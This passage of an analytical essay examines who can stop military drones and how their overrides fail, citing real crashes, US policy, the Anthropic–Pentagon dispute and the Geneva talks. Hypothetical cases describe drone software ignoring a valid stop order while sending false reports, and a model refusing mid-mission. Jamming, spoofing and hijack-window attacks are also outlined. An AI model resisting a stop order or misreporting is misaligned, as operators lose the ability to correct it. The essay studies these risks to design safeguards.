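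Shooting down the S-70 ended its flight but didn't prevent Ukraine from getting the wreckage. Investigators soon reached it, and photographs of one part identified the aircraft as the fourth prototype.

An American crew did better with a Reaper on 31 August 2025, though the case became public only in August 2026. According to the U.S. Air Force's report, the engine failed after a 19-hour mission over the Middle East because a worn wire had disrupted its fuel supply. The aircraft twice tried to restart the engine by itself, and the crew in South Dakota then tried twice by hand. A liaison officer told them to land as softly as they could, and they glided the Reaper to a patch of fairly flat, isolated ground. US forces then removed its sensitive equipment and demolished the rest, a loss of $23.6 million.

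Nobody had hijacked this aircraft, and its operators could still steer it until it landed, but they could no longer bring it home. US forces destroyed the drone after it had landed, so they were not trying to stop a dangerous flight. White (2026), in *US destroyed a lost Reaper drone after hard landing in Middle East*, notes that US forces commonly bomb disabled aircraft to keep them from an enemy. In the Yeti stories, a captured robot escapes once somebody puts back its control sphere. Demolition is the surest way to prevent someone from reactivating a real drone in a similar way.

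### What nobody can call back

None of these means affects a weapon the drone has already released. A bomb that steers itself to a set of coordinates will go there even if the operator regains control a second after its release. A crew can sometimes divert a laser-guided missile by moving the laser spot, but only if they still control the laser and have somewhere harmless to point it. If the missile has neither laser guidance nor a receiver for an abort order, regaining control of the drone only prevents further launches.

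Once an intruder has watched the drone's video or copied its software, the owner can change the keys but can't take back the information. Terminating the flight may even expose that information to others, by dropping the aircraft where an enemy can collect it.

### Whether every override is another way in

On 29 March 1999, a Global Hawk on a test flight in California rolled onto its back, dived and hit the desert. Time's *The Pentagon Capers* reports that it had first shut down its engine, erased its classified data and set its flaps for a spiral. It had received a flight termination command from a team at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada, who were testing their own transmitter for a later flight. The drone had no way to distinguish their signal from one meant for it. The transmitter was more than 250 kilometres away, according to the journalist Guy Norris, but the Global Hawk was flying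 high enough to receive it. Flight International put the loss at $45 million and noted that the two ranges were not required to coordinate their frequencies in daily operations.

In this accident, a safety device destroyed a healthy aircraft, and nobody could stop it because the device had priority over everything else. An enemy would like to do the same thing deliberately. Each added override also brings another receiver, another key and more software, any of which may contain a flaw.

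Better authentication answers part of this objection. In the NASA presentation *Advanced Command Destruct System (ACDS) Enhanced Flight Termination System (EFTS)*, Tow (2011) says that the Global Hawk crash and the accidental termination of a missile in 2001 led to a new system with encrypted commands. NASA's version was ready for use in March 2010, eleven years after the crash, and by 2011 it had supported about 80 ground and flight tests without a failure. That is a good record against accidents, but as far as the presentation shows, none of those tests involved a determined attacker.

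Encryption can't stop a jammer from setting off a fail-safe that responds to a lost signal, because jamming doesn't require a key. Suppose the drone has two channels that each fail independently 5 per cent of the time. If losing either one sets off the fail-safe, it will go off nearly 10 per cent of the time. If the drone must lose both, it will go off 0.25 per cent of the time, though an enemy who can jam both channels can still set it off. The Range Commanders Council allows designers to require the loss of both, and warns them to look for faults that would stop the drone from noticing that it had lost a valid signal.

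Whether an override is worth having depends on this comparison:

chance of needing it × harm it prevents > chance of a false trigger × harm that causes

Flight termination is easy to justify on a test range, where the aircraft are experimental, people live nearby and there is usually no enemy. Over a battlefield, an enemy is trying to trigger the termination system, and the number of aircraft it destroys may exceed the number of lives it saves.

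The objection is strongest against overrides that give someone new powers, such as a master key that lets any station fly any drone. A thief could use that key as well as the owner could, but would find an override that only takes powers away much less useful. Forging an order to lock the missiles only makes the drone harmless for a while, and jamming the link for the same purpose achieves no more. This is another reason to require less proof for locking the drone's weapons than for releasing them, and to apply the stricter standard to handovers and flight termination. An enemy will still exploit the lock to protect targets, and an army that wants to be able to recall its weapons has to accept some of that.

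### The example drone in four kinds of trouble

Suppose the example drone was built with a second satellite channel, a safety monitor on its own chip, and missiles that stay locked unless the drone has a current permission. The drone needs a new permission every 10 minutes, and the owner keeps the renewal key at a different base from the control station.

In the first case, a jammer cuts the main link. The operator switches to the second channel and regains control of the drone within minutes. If the jammer blocks both, the missiles lock when the permission runs out, and the monitor flies the drone home, where a direct radio link can reach it. The operator loses only the patrol. Shooting the drone down would be a waste, since it is already returning.

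Spoofing is harder to notice. False satellite signals make the drone appear 40 kilometres from its real position, so the map shows it over open sea when it is above a coastal town. The drone would obey a correct order at once, so new keys and a second channel don't help. Neither does permission that expires, because the operator sees nothing wrong and keeps renewing it. To recover the drone, the operator needs an independent check on its position, for example from the camera or from sensors that track its motion. Once warned, the operator can steer by compass heading and landmarks. Until then, flight termination would be the worst choice, because the drone would fall on the town while the map showed it over water.

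A hijacker who takes over the control station can fly the drone until its current permission lapses. Suppose the takeover happens 60 kilometres from a port, just after a renewal. The hijacker has 10 minutes, enough to fly 50 kilometres. The monitor then flies the drone away from the port and rejects the station's commands until the owner has issued new keys. The owner recovers the aircraft even if nobody noticed the theft. But by then the drone has come within 10 kilometres of the port with its missiles unlocked, which may be close enough to fire. To prevent such an attack, the lock would have to open for only one approved shot at a time, with the approval coming from the other base.

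In the last case, the drone's own software ignores a valid order to stop. New keys or a second channel don't help, because they deliver the order to the same software. The operator needs the monitor, which can disconnect the mission software and fly the drone home. The monitor's control doesn't depend on the software being uncertain about its target, as deference does in the off-switch game. If the software has also been sending false reports, the operator may not know that the drone needs to be stopped, and the only protection left is the limits built into the monitor.

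A corrupted update produces the same symptoms and needs the same remedy, unless the update also changed the monitor. Hobbs and colleagues point out that with Simplex, engineers don't have to verify the safety mechanism again each time they change the main controller. The makers can therefore replace the mission software every few weeks and leave the monitor unchanged for years and disconnected from the update server.

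If the same server delivers updates for the mission software, the monitor and the missile lock, one bad file can disable all three on every drone that installs it. The owner would then have to rely on fighters or, if the drones have a separate system for it, flight termination. A fighter might catch a single drone in 52 minutes, but if forty were in the air, most would reach their targets before fighters could stop them.

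## Who holds the override

Several people could stop the example drone on its coastal patrol. The operator can order it home, and the operator's commander can tell the operator to. Whoever keeps the renewal key at the other base can let the drone's permission lapse. The satellite company can close the channel, and the manufacturer could in principle send an update that grounds the whole fleet. Only some of these people have the authority to stop the drone, and those who do may be unable to. An engineer at the satellite company may be able to cut it off without authorization when the operator's video feed has frozen and the operator can't control it.

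Rules and contracts determine who is entitled to stop a drone. That person's ability to stop it depends on the five conditions for reasserting an override, which most of the rules barely cover.

### Three standards for the human role

Campaigners and many governments that want a treaty on autonomous weapons prefer the phrase "meaningful human control." The British group Article 36, which has promoted it since 2013, asks for predictable and reliable technology, a user with accurate information about the weapon and its surroundings, timely human judgment, some ability to intervene, and someone who answers for the result. By that standard, an operator who has a stop button but can't tell when to press it does not have meaningful control.

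The American standard is "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Just Security points out that this phrase has no agreed definition. In 2016, American diplomats told the United Nations that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right amount of judgment depends on where and how an army uses the weapon. The standard does not require constant human control, so in some cases a person could exercise all of the judgment before launch.

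A third phrase, "meaningful human command", presents deciding beforehand as a strength. In 2023 Kate Devitt, an Australian researcher, proposed a version modelled on the advance care directive, which a patient can sign to tell doctors what to do once the patient can no longer decide. In her "advance control directive", people would deliberate beforehand over what a weapon may do, and take responsibility for it, in situations that will move too fast or too slowly for anyone to supervise.

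Suppose a commander sends a drone with its link switched off to attack any missile boat in a marked stretch of sea over the next two hours. Devitt's standard could allow this if the commander understood the weapon and set the limits carefully. The American standard could also allow it if senior officials had approved the weapon for that use. The attack would probably fail Article 36's test because nobody could intervene for two hours. Some supporters of meaningful control, however, might accept tight limits on time and place instead of the ability to intervene.

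A drone with no override can meet a standard that lets human judgment end at launch. If an intruder had altered such a drone's target list before take-off, it might not follow the limits its commander set, and nobody could call it back.

### What the American directive requires

The US directive on autonomy in weapons covers hijacking as well as human judgment, and its two versions describe hijacking differently. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) called for weapons robust enough to minimise failures that could lead to "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties". The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) refers instead to "unauthorized parties interfering with the operation of the system".

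Interference is the wider term. It covers jamming and spoofing, in which an outsider may gain no control, so the newer wording better fits most of what happens to real drones. But dropping the older phrase seems to leave a gap. The 2023 text defines minimising failure as reducing "unintended engagements" to an acceptable level while still meeting the mission's objectives. A hijacked drone firing on the wrong people would count as an unintended engagement, but an outsider stealing a drone and landing it without firing a shot would not.

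A more practical change is that the 2023 version drops the 2012 requirement that semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed aircraft be designed not to choose new targets for themselves when communications fail. Weapons like the one in the Swedish test are now making that requirement relevant. A drone with a mode for choosing its own targets would generally still need approval from senior officials, even if an army said the mode was only for use under jamming.

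Both versions of the directive require the operator's controls to provide clear procedures for activating and deactivating the system's functions. This is the nearest the directive comes to a general duty to provide an override, but it mainly covers the controls. If the radio link were jammed, the operator could follow a clear deactivation procedure and it would have no effect. Other passages help fill this gap by requiring weapons to work as expected against an enemy who takes realistic countermeasures. Weapons that can't complete an attack within the time and area their commanders intended must break it off or request further input from the operator. The Pentagon's ethical principles, which the 2023 text incorporates, also call for the ability to disengage or deactivate an AI system that behaves in unintended ways.

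The directive's strongest guarantee applies only to "operator-supervised" autonomous weapons. By definition, these must let the operator step in and end an attack before it does unacceptable damage, even if the weapon has malfunctioned. The duty to provide clear procedures sets no such time limit. The directive also recognises autonomous weapons that are not operator-supervised, and the guarantee does not cover them.

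The directive requires three senior officials to approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding, unless the deputy secretary of defence waives the requirement for an urgent military need. It doesn't specify who may stop a particular drone in use, and leaves that decision to commanders and operators under their rules of engagement. It also excludes unarmed drones, such as the captured Sentinel, and autonomous tools for cyber operations, so it would not cover an AI agent built to break into an enemy's drones.

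KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The auditors surveyed ten officials, each working on a different military AI project. Three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring their project after deployment, and four said their project's requirements did not align with the Pentagon's six tenets for responsible AI. The office that helps teach those tenets had filled three of its ten posts.

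Ten projects out of more than 300 are a small sample. Some were at an early stage, not all were weapons, and the tenets come from a memo that officials are encouraged to follow. But if an autonomous weapon needs senior approval, the directive does require a monitoring regime before the weapon enters service. If an official doesn't know whether anyone will monitor the system, they can't be sure anyone will notice when it needs to be stopped.

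### A veto in name only

On 23 March 2003, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Patriot system had identified the aircraft as an enemy missile. According to the British Ministry of Defence's summary of its inquiry, the battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and had trained to react quickly and to trust the system. If they had waited, the system would probably have changed its classification as the Tornado's path changed.

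The Patriot crew had the authority to hold fire, but they lacked time and good information, and their training discouraged them from doubting the information they had. Such control is nominal because a person is allowed to refuse but cannot know when to. The tendency to accept a computer's judgment without enough checking is called automation bias.

Checks on targets in Gaza were reportedly even shorter. In 2024 unnamed intelligence officers told the Israeli magazine +972 that they had often spent about 20 seconds on each person a system called Lavender had marked as a target, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. The Israeli military disputed the account and said that its analysts had to verify targets independently. Outsiders cannot easily check the officers' claim, but if it is right, these checks could have caught only the most obvious errors.

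Workload can produce the same result without pressure to hurry. Suppose each drone proposes 12 targets an hour, 5 per cent of the proposals are wrong, and a proper check takes three minutes, so an operator can check 20 proposals an hour. Suppose also that a proper check catches every error and that the operator approves unchecked proposals on trust.

| Drones per operator | Proposals per hour | Time available for each | Wrong attacks approved per hour |
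|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 5 minutes | 0 |
| 2 | 24 | 2.5 minutes | 0.2 |
| 5 | 60 | 1 minute | 2 |
| 10 | 120 | 30 seconds | 5 |
| 20 | 240 | 15 seconds | 11 |

The numbers in this table are invented, but armies do want to move down it. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande, reports that hitting one target with a small first-person-view drone in Ukraine now takes three to six people. The paper argues that only software can reduce that number, and that human operators cannot keep up with the amount of data or the pace of decisions that future drone warfare will demand. The operator's legal right to refuse is the same in every row of the table.

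Experience may not correct an operator who approves everything, because that operator is still right 95 per cent of the time and may never find out about some of the mistakes. Drone software that defers to people because their answers are informative, like the robot in the off-switch game, would also have no reason to ask an operator who always says yes.

An approval can also go out of date. Just Security describes a hypothetical brigade that sends a swarm of drones to attack a specific formation of enemy tanks seen by a reconnaissance aircraft 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The commander approved an attack on a formation that no longer exists, and it isn't clear whether the drones may hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to it. It is equally unclear how far the commander is responsible if the drones hit the wrong vehicles.

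Armies could test whether operators really control their drones instead of assuming that anyone at a screen does. In an exercise, they could mix known false targets into the drones' target proposals and count how many the operators reject, then repeat this with more drones per operator until the rejection rate drops. They could also limit each drone to proposing targets no faster than its operator can check them. Many officers object that this would slow the fleet.

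### When a required veto is a weakness

The officers object on two grounds, speed and jamming. The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War* quotes Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, telling a Senate hearing in May 2026 that the directive "absolutely needs updating". One of his examples was a planned space-based interceptor that might destroy a hypersonic missile within 90 seconds of its launch, before the missile could release decoys.

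The time left for a person is

time for a decision = time until it is too late − time to detect and track − time for the interceptor to arrive

If a missile were 90 seconds away, detection and tracking took 30 seconds, and the interceptor needed 45, a person would have 15 seconds, enough to press a button but not to check whether the computer is right. Requiring someone to approve each shot would at best add a decision in name only, and at worst the missile would get through while the officer hesitated.

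An enemy can protect a target by jamming the link to a drone that needs approval to fire, and this argument applies to slower weapons too. Bondar and Mande call that link the drone's one critical weakness, and add that the United States can't risk deliberating while Russia learns from fully autonomous weapons in Ukraine. The competitive pressure is real, but their paper also concludes that nobody has yet fielded a drone that does everything from planning its route to choosing its target, although Russia has come closest.

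The need for speed justifies acting without a check in fewer cases than its supporters sometimes suggest. An incoming missile leaves no time for a check and is unlikely to be mistaken for a fishing boat. The directive already exempts operator-supervised weapons from the special senior review when they defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or overwhelming attacks, provided that they target equipment and not people. The example drone, circling for hours above a coast, can usually wait several minutes for an answer about a boat.

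A weapon can also act without approval and still accept a veto. In the missile case, the system could fire unless an officer stopped it, and the officer would have 15 seconds to prevent a mistake. Jamming would remove the veto, but the defence would still work. The same arrangement is riskier for an attack drone, because a jammed drone could fire with nobody able to stop it.

Requiring approval for each shot and being able to call the drone off are therefore separate safeguards, and an army could give up the first while keeping the second. Limits on area and duration can provide some protection when neither is available. Admiral Frank Bradley, who heads US Special Operations Command, seemed to have something like this in mind when he said that he could see AI choosing targets in future. He added that people would need confidence that it would "deliver violence only where we intend it to be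 delivered", according to AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). However, the operator cannot rely on confidence gained before launch to detect later tampering with the drone.

### The presidential memorandum

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which orders military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. The memorandum also requires their AI to be "steerable" and "controllable", and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and its results and take corrective action. An operator needs nearly the same ability to reassert an override, but the definition doesn't specify how quickly the correction must work.

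The memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and required it to review the text every year. A week after the signing, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the risks that a rapid update could create for American and allied forces. He asked how the Pentagon would reduce those risks if the new version sped up fielding, shortened testing, or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment.

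A limited news search in late 2026 found no report that the Pentagon had issued the update. It may have missed the deadline or released the new text with little publicity, so it is unclear whether the 2023 wording is still in force.

Bondar and Mande want the revision to cover more than the drone. They think software that gathers reports, assigns targets and directs many drones at once should count as an autonomous weapon if it can select and attack targets without further human intervention. Stopping one drone achieves little if the software sends another, so a commander would also need an override for the software. A hijacker who seized the software would not need to seize the drones one by one.

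Hegseth also plans an Autonomous Warfare Command, which might change who gives the orders. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports a target of 1 October 2027 for the command's first operations. The command's approved mission is to work with industry and the rest of the armed forces to build and sustain large numbers of affordable unmanned systems. The mission statement does not indicate who could stop one in flight.

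Even the command's legal basis is in doubt. Vincent reports that creating it requires authorisation from Congress. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide, *Pentagon Seeks To Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* (2026), concludes that the president can create the command under existing law but may need Congress to give it the planned budget and purchasing powers. If the command ends up flying drones on behalf of regional commanders, someone will have to specify in writing whose order to stop a drone must be followed.

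### Whether a supplier should hold an override

The memorandum is clearer about who should not be able to stop a weapon. It tells agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company or adversary can block, disable or degrade an AI system that American forces depend on. It also says that no one may materially modify such a system without the government's knowledge and approval. Contracts can bind companies, but keeping adversaries out requires sound authentication and well-guarded keys.

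The wording doesn't make clear whether the government could approve a supplier's off switch or only modifications. On the stricter reading, a manufacturer could send the example drone new software with the government's permission, but could never keep a means of grounding it.

*Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* (Freedberg, 2026) links this part of the memorandum to an earlier dispute with Anthropic, the maker of Claude. According to AP, Anthropic wanted its contract to guarantee that the military would not use its technology in fully autonomous weapons or for surveillance of Americans. Hegseth insisted that the company had to allow any use the Pentagon considered lawful.

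In February and March 2026, after Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed the safeguards, Trump tried to stop all federal agencies from using Claude, and Hegseth sought to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, a designation meant to protect against sabotage by foreign adversaries. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes these actions as unprecedented coercion of a leading American technology company. Anthropic sued. By October it was asking the full federal appeals court in Washington to rehear its challenge to the label, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules*.

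According to AP, Anthropic was asking for a promise about how the military would use its model. A promise differs from an override because if the army breaks it, the company can go to court, but the operator keeps control of the drone in the meantime. The distinction is less clear if the model runs on the company's own computers, because the company could withdraw it, or if the company has trained the model to refuse certain tasks. The model might then refuse in the middle of a mission, which to an operator could look much like software resisting a valid order.

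The government's case rests on accountability. A president and the officers below him answer for the use of force through elections, courts and military discipline, while a company's chief executive does not. Soldiers also need to know that a tool will keep working during a battle. Bondar and Mande argue that software for directing drones, like the nuclear arsenal, is too important for a private company to own. They say government ownership would protect it from chief executives' decisions, but they would still leave its development to private firms.

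One argument for letting a supplier set limits is that it built the model and may have the best evidence of when the model fails. "Any lawful use" also gives less protection than it seems to, because the law on autonomous weapons is unsettled and the Pentagon can rewrite its own policy. A limit in a contract stays in place until both sides agree to change it. The memorandum makes it risky for suppliers to insist on such limits, because it directs agencies to end contracts with companies whose conduct repeatedly conflicts with its policies. A law firm, in a summary on Mondaq, interprets this as applying to AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products.

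A supplier's live off-switch is much harder to justify than a limit on use. One key might stop every drone of a type, so a wartime enemy would have a strong reason to steal it, and AI agents have already proved good at breaking into company networks. An override that can only stop drones is fairly harmless when used on one patrol, but grounding an army's whole fleet could decide a battle. The supplier would also rarely know enough about a flight to judge whether stopping it was safe.

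Suppliers can influence how an army uses its drones without holding an override. They can refuse to sell, negotiate limits before delivery, and warn the army when they discover a fault, leaving the army to decide whether to ground its aircraft. The Pentagon could therefore accept a limit on autonomous weapons without giving anyone outside the chain of command a way to disable its drones, though a court or government would still have to judge separately whether Anthropic's limits were the right ones.

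### The Geneva talks

An American directive binds only Americans, and the Pentagon can revise it. In November 2026, members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers, met in Geneva to decide what to do about autonomous weapons. According to Anews, they gave a group of government experts two years to develop an international instrument. The experts will also recommend its legal force, including whether it should be a binding protocol.

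António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted states to conclude a binding agreement by the end of 2026. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, still called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that the conference had not agreed to negotiate one immediately. It wants states to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. It pointed to a resolution that a UN General Assembly committee had approved the month before, in which 163 states called for negotiations.

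The convention's members decide by consensus, so a large majority is not enough. Anews does not identify the states that held out in November. In earlier rounds, the United States and Russia resisted a new treaty, arguing that the existing laws of war already covered these weapons. American defence leaders have said that the country may have to develop such weapons if its competitors do. Just Security attributes the slow progress partly to disagreement over what a lethal autonomous weapon is, since governments can hardly promise to keep control of weapons they define differently.

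A binding treaty would help an operator before any hijacking if it required armies to build weapons that someone can still call off, and to show that the override works under jamming and at the pace of a real battle. The Red Cross's proposed ban on unpredictable weapons might even cover a drone whose software sometimes ignores a genuine order to stop. A treaty would not restrain a hijacker, who is breaking the law anyway.
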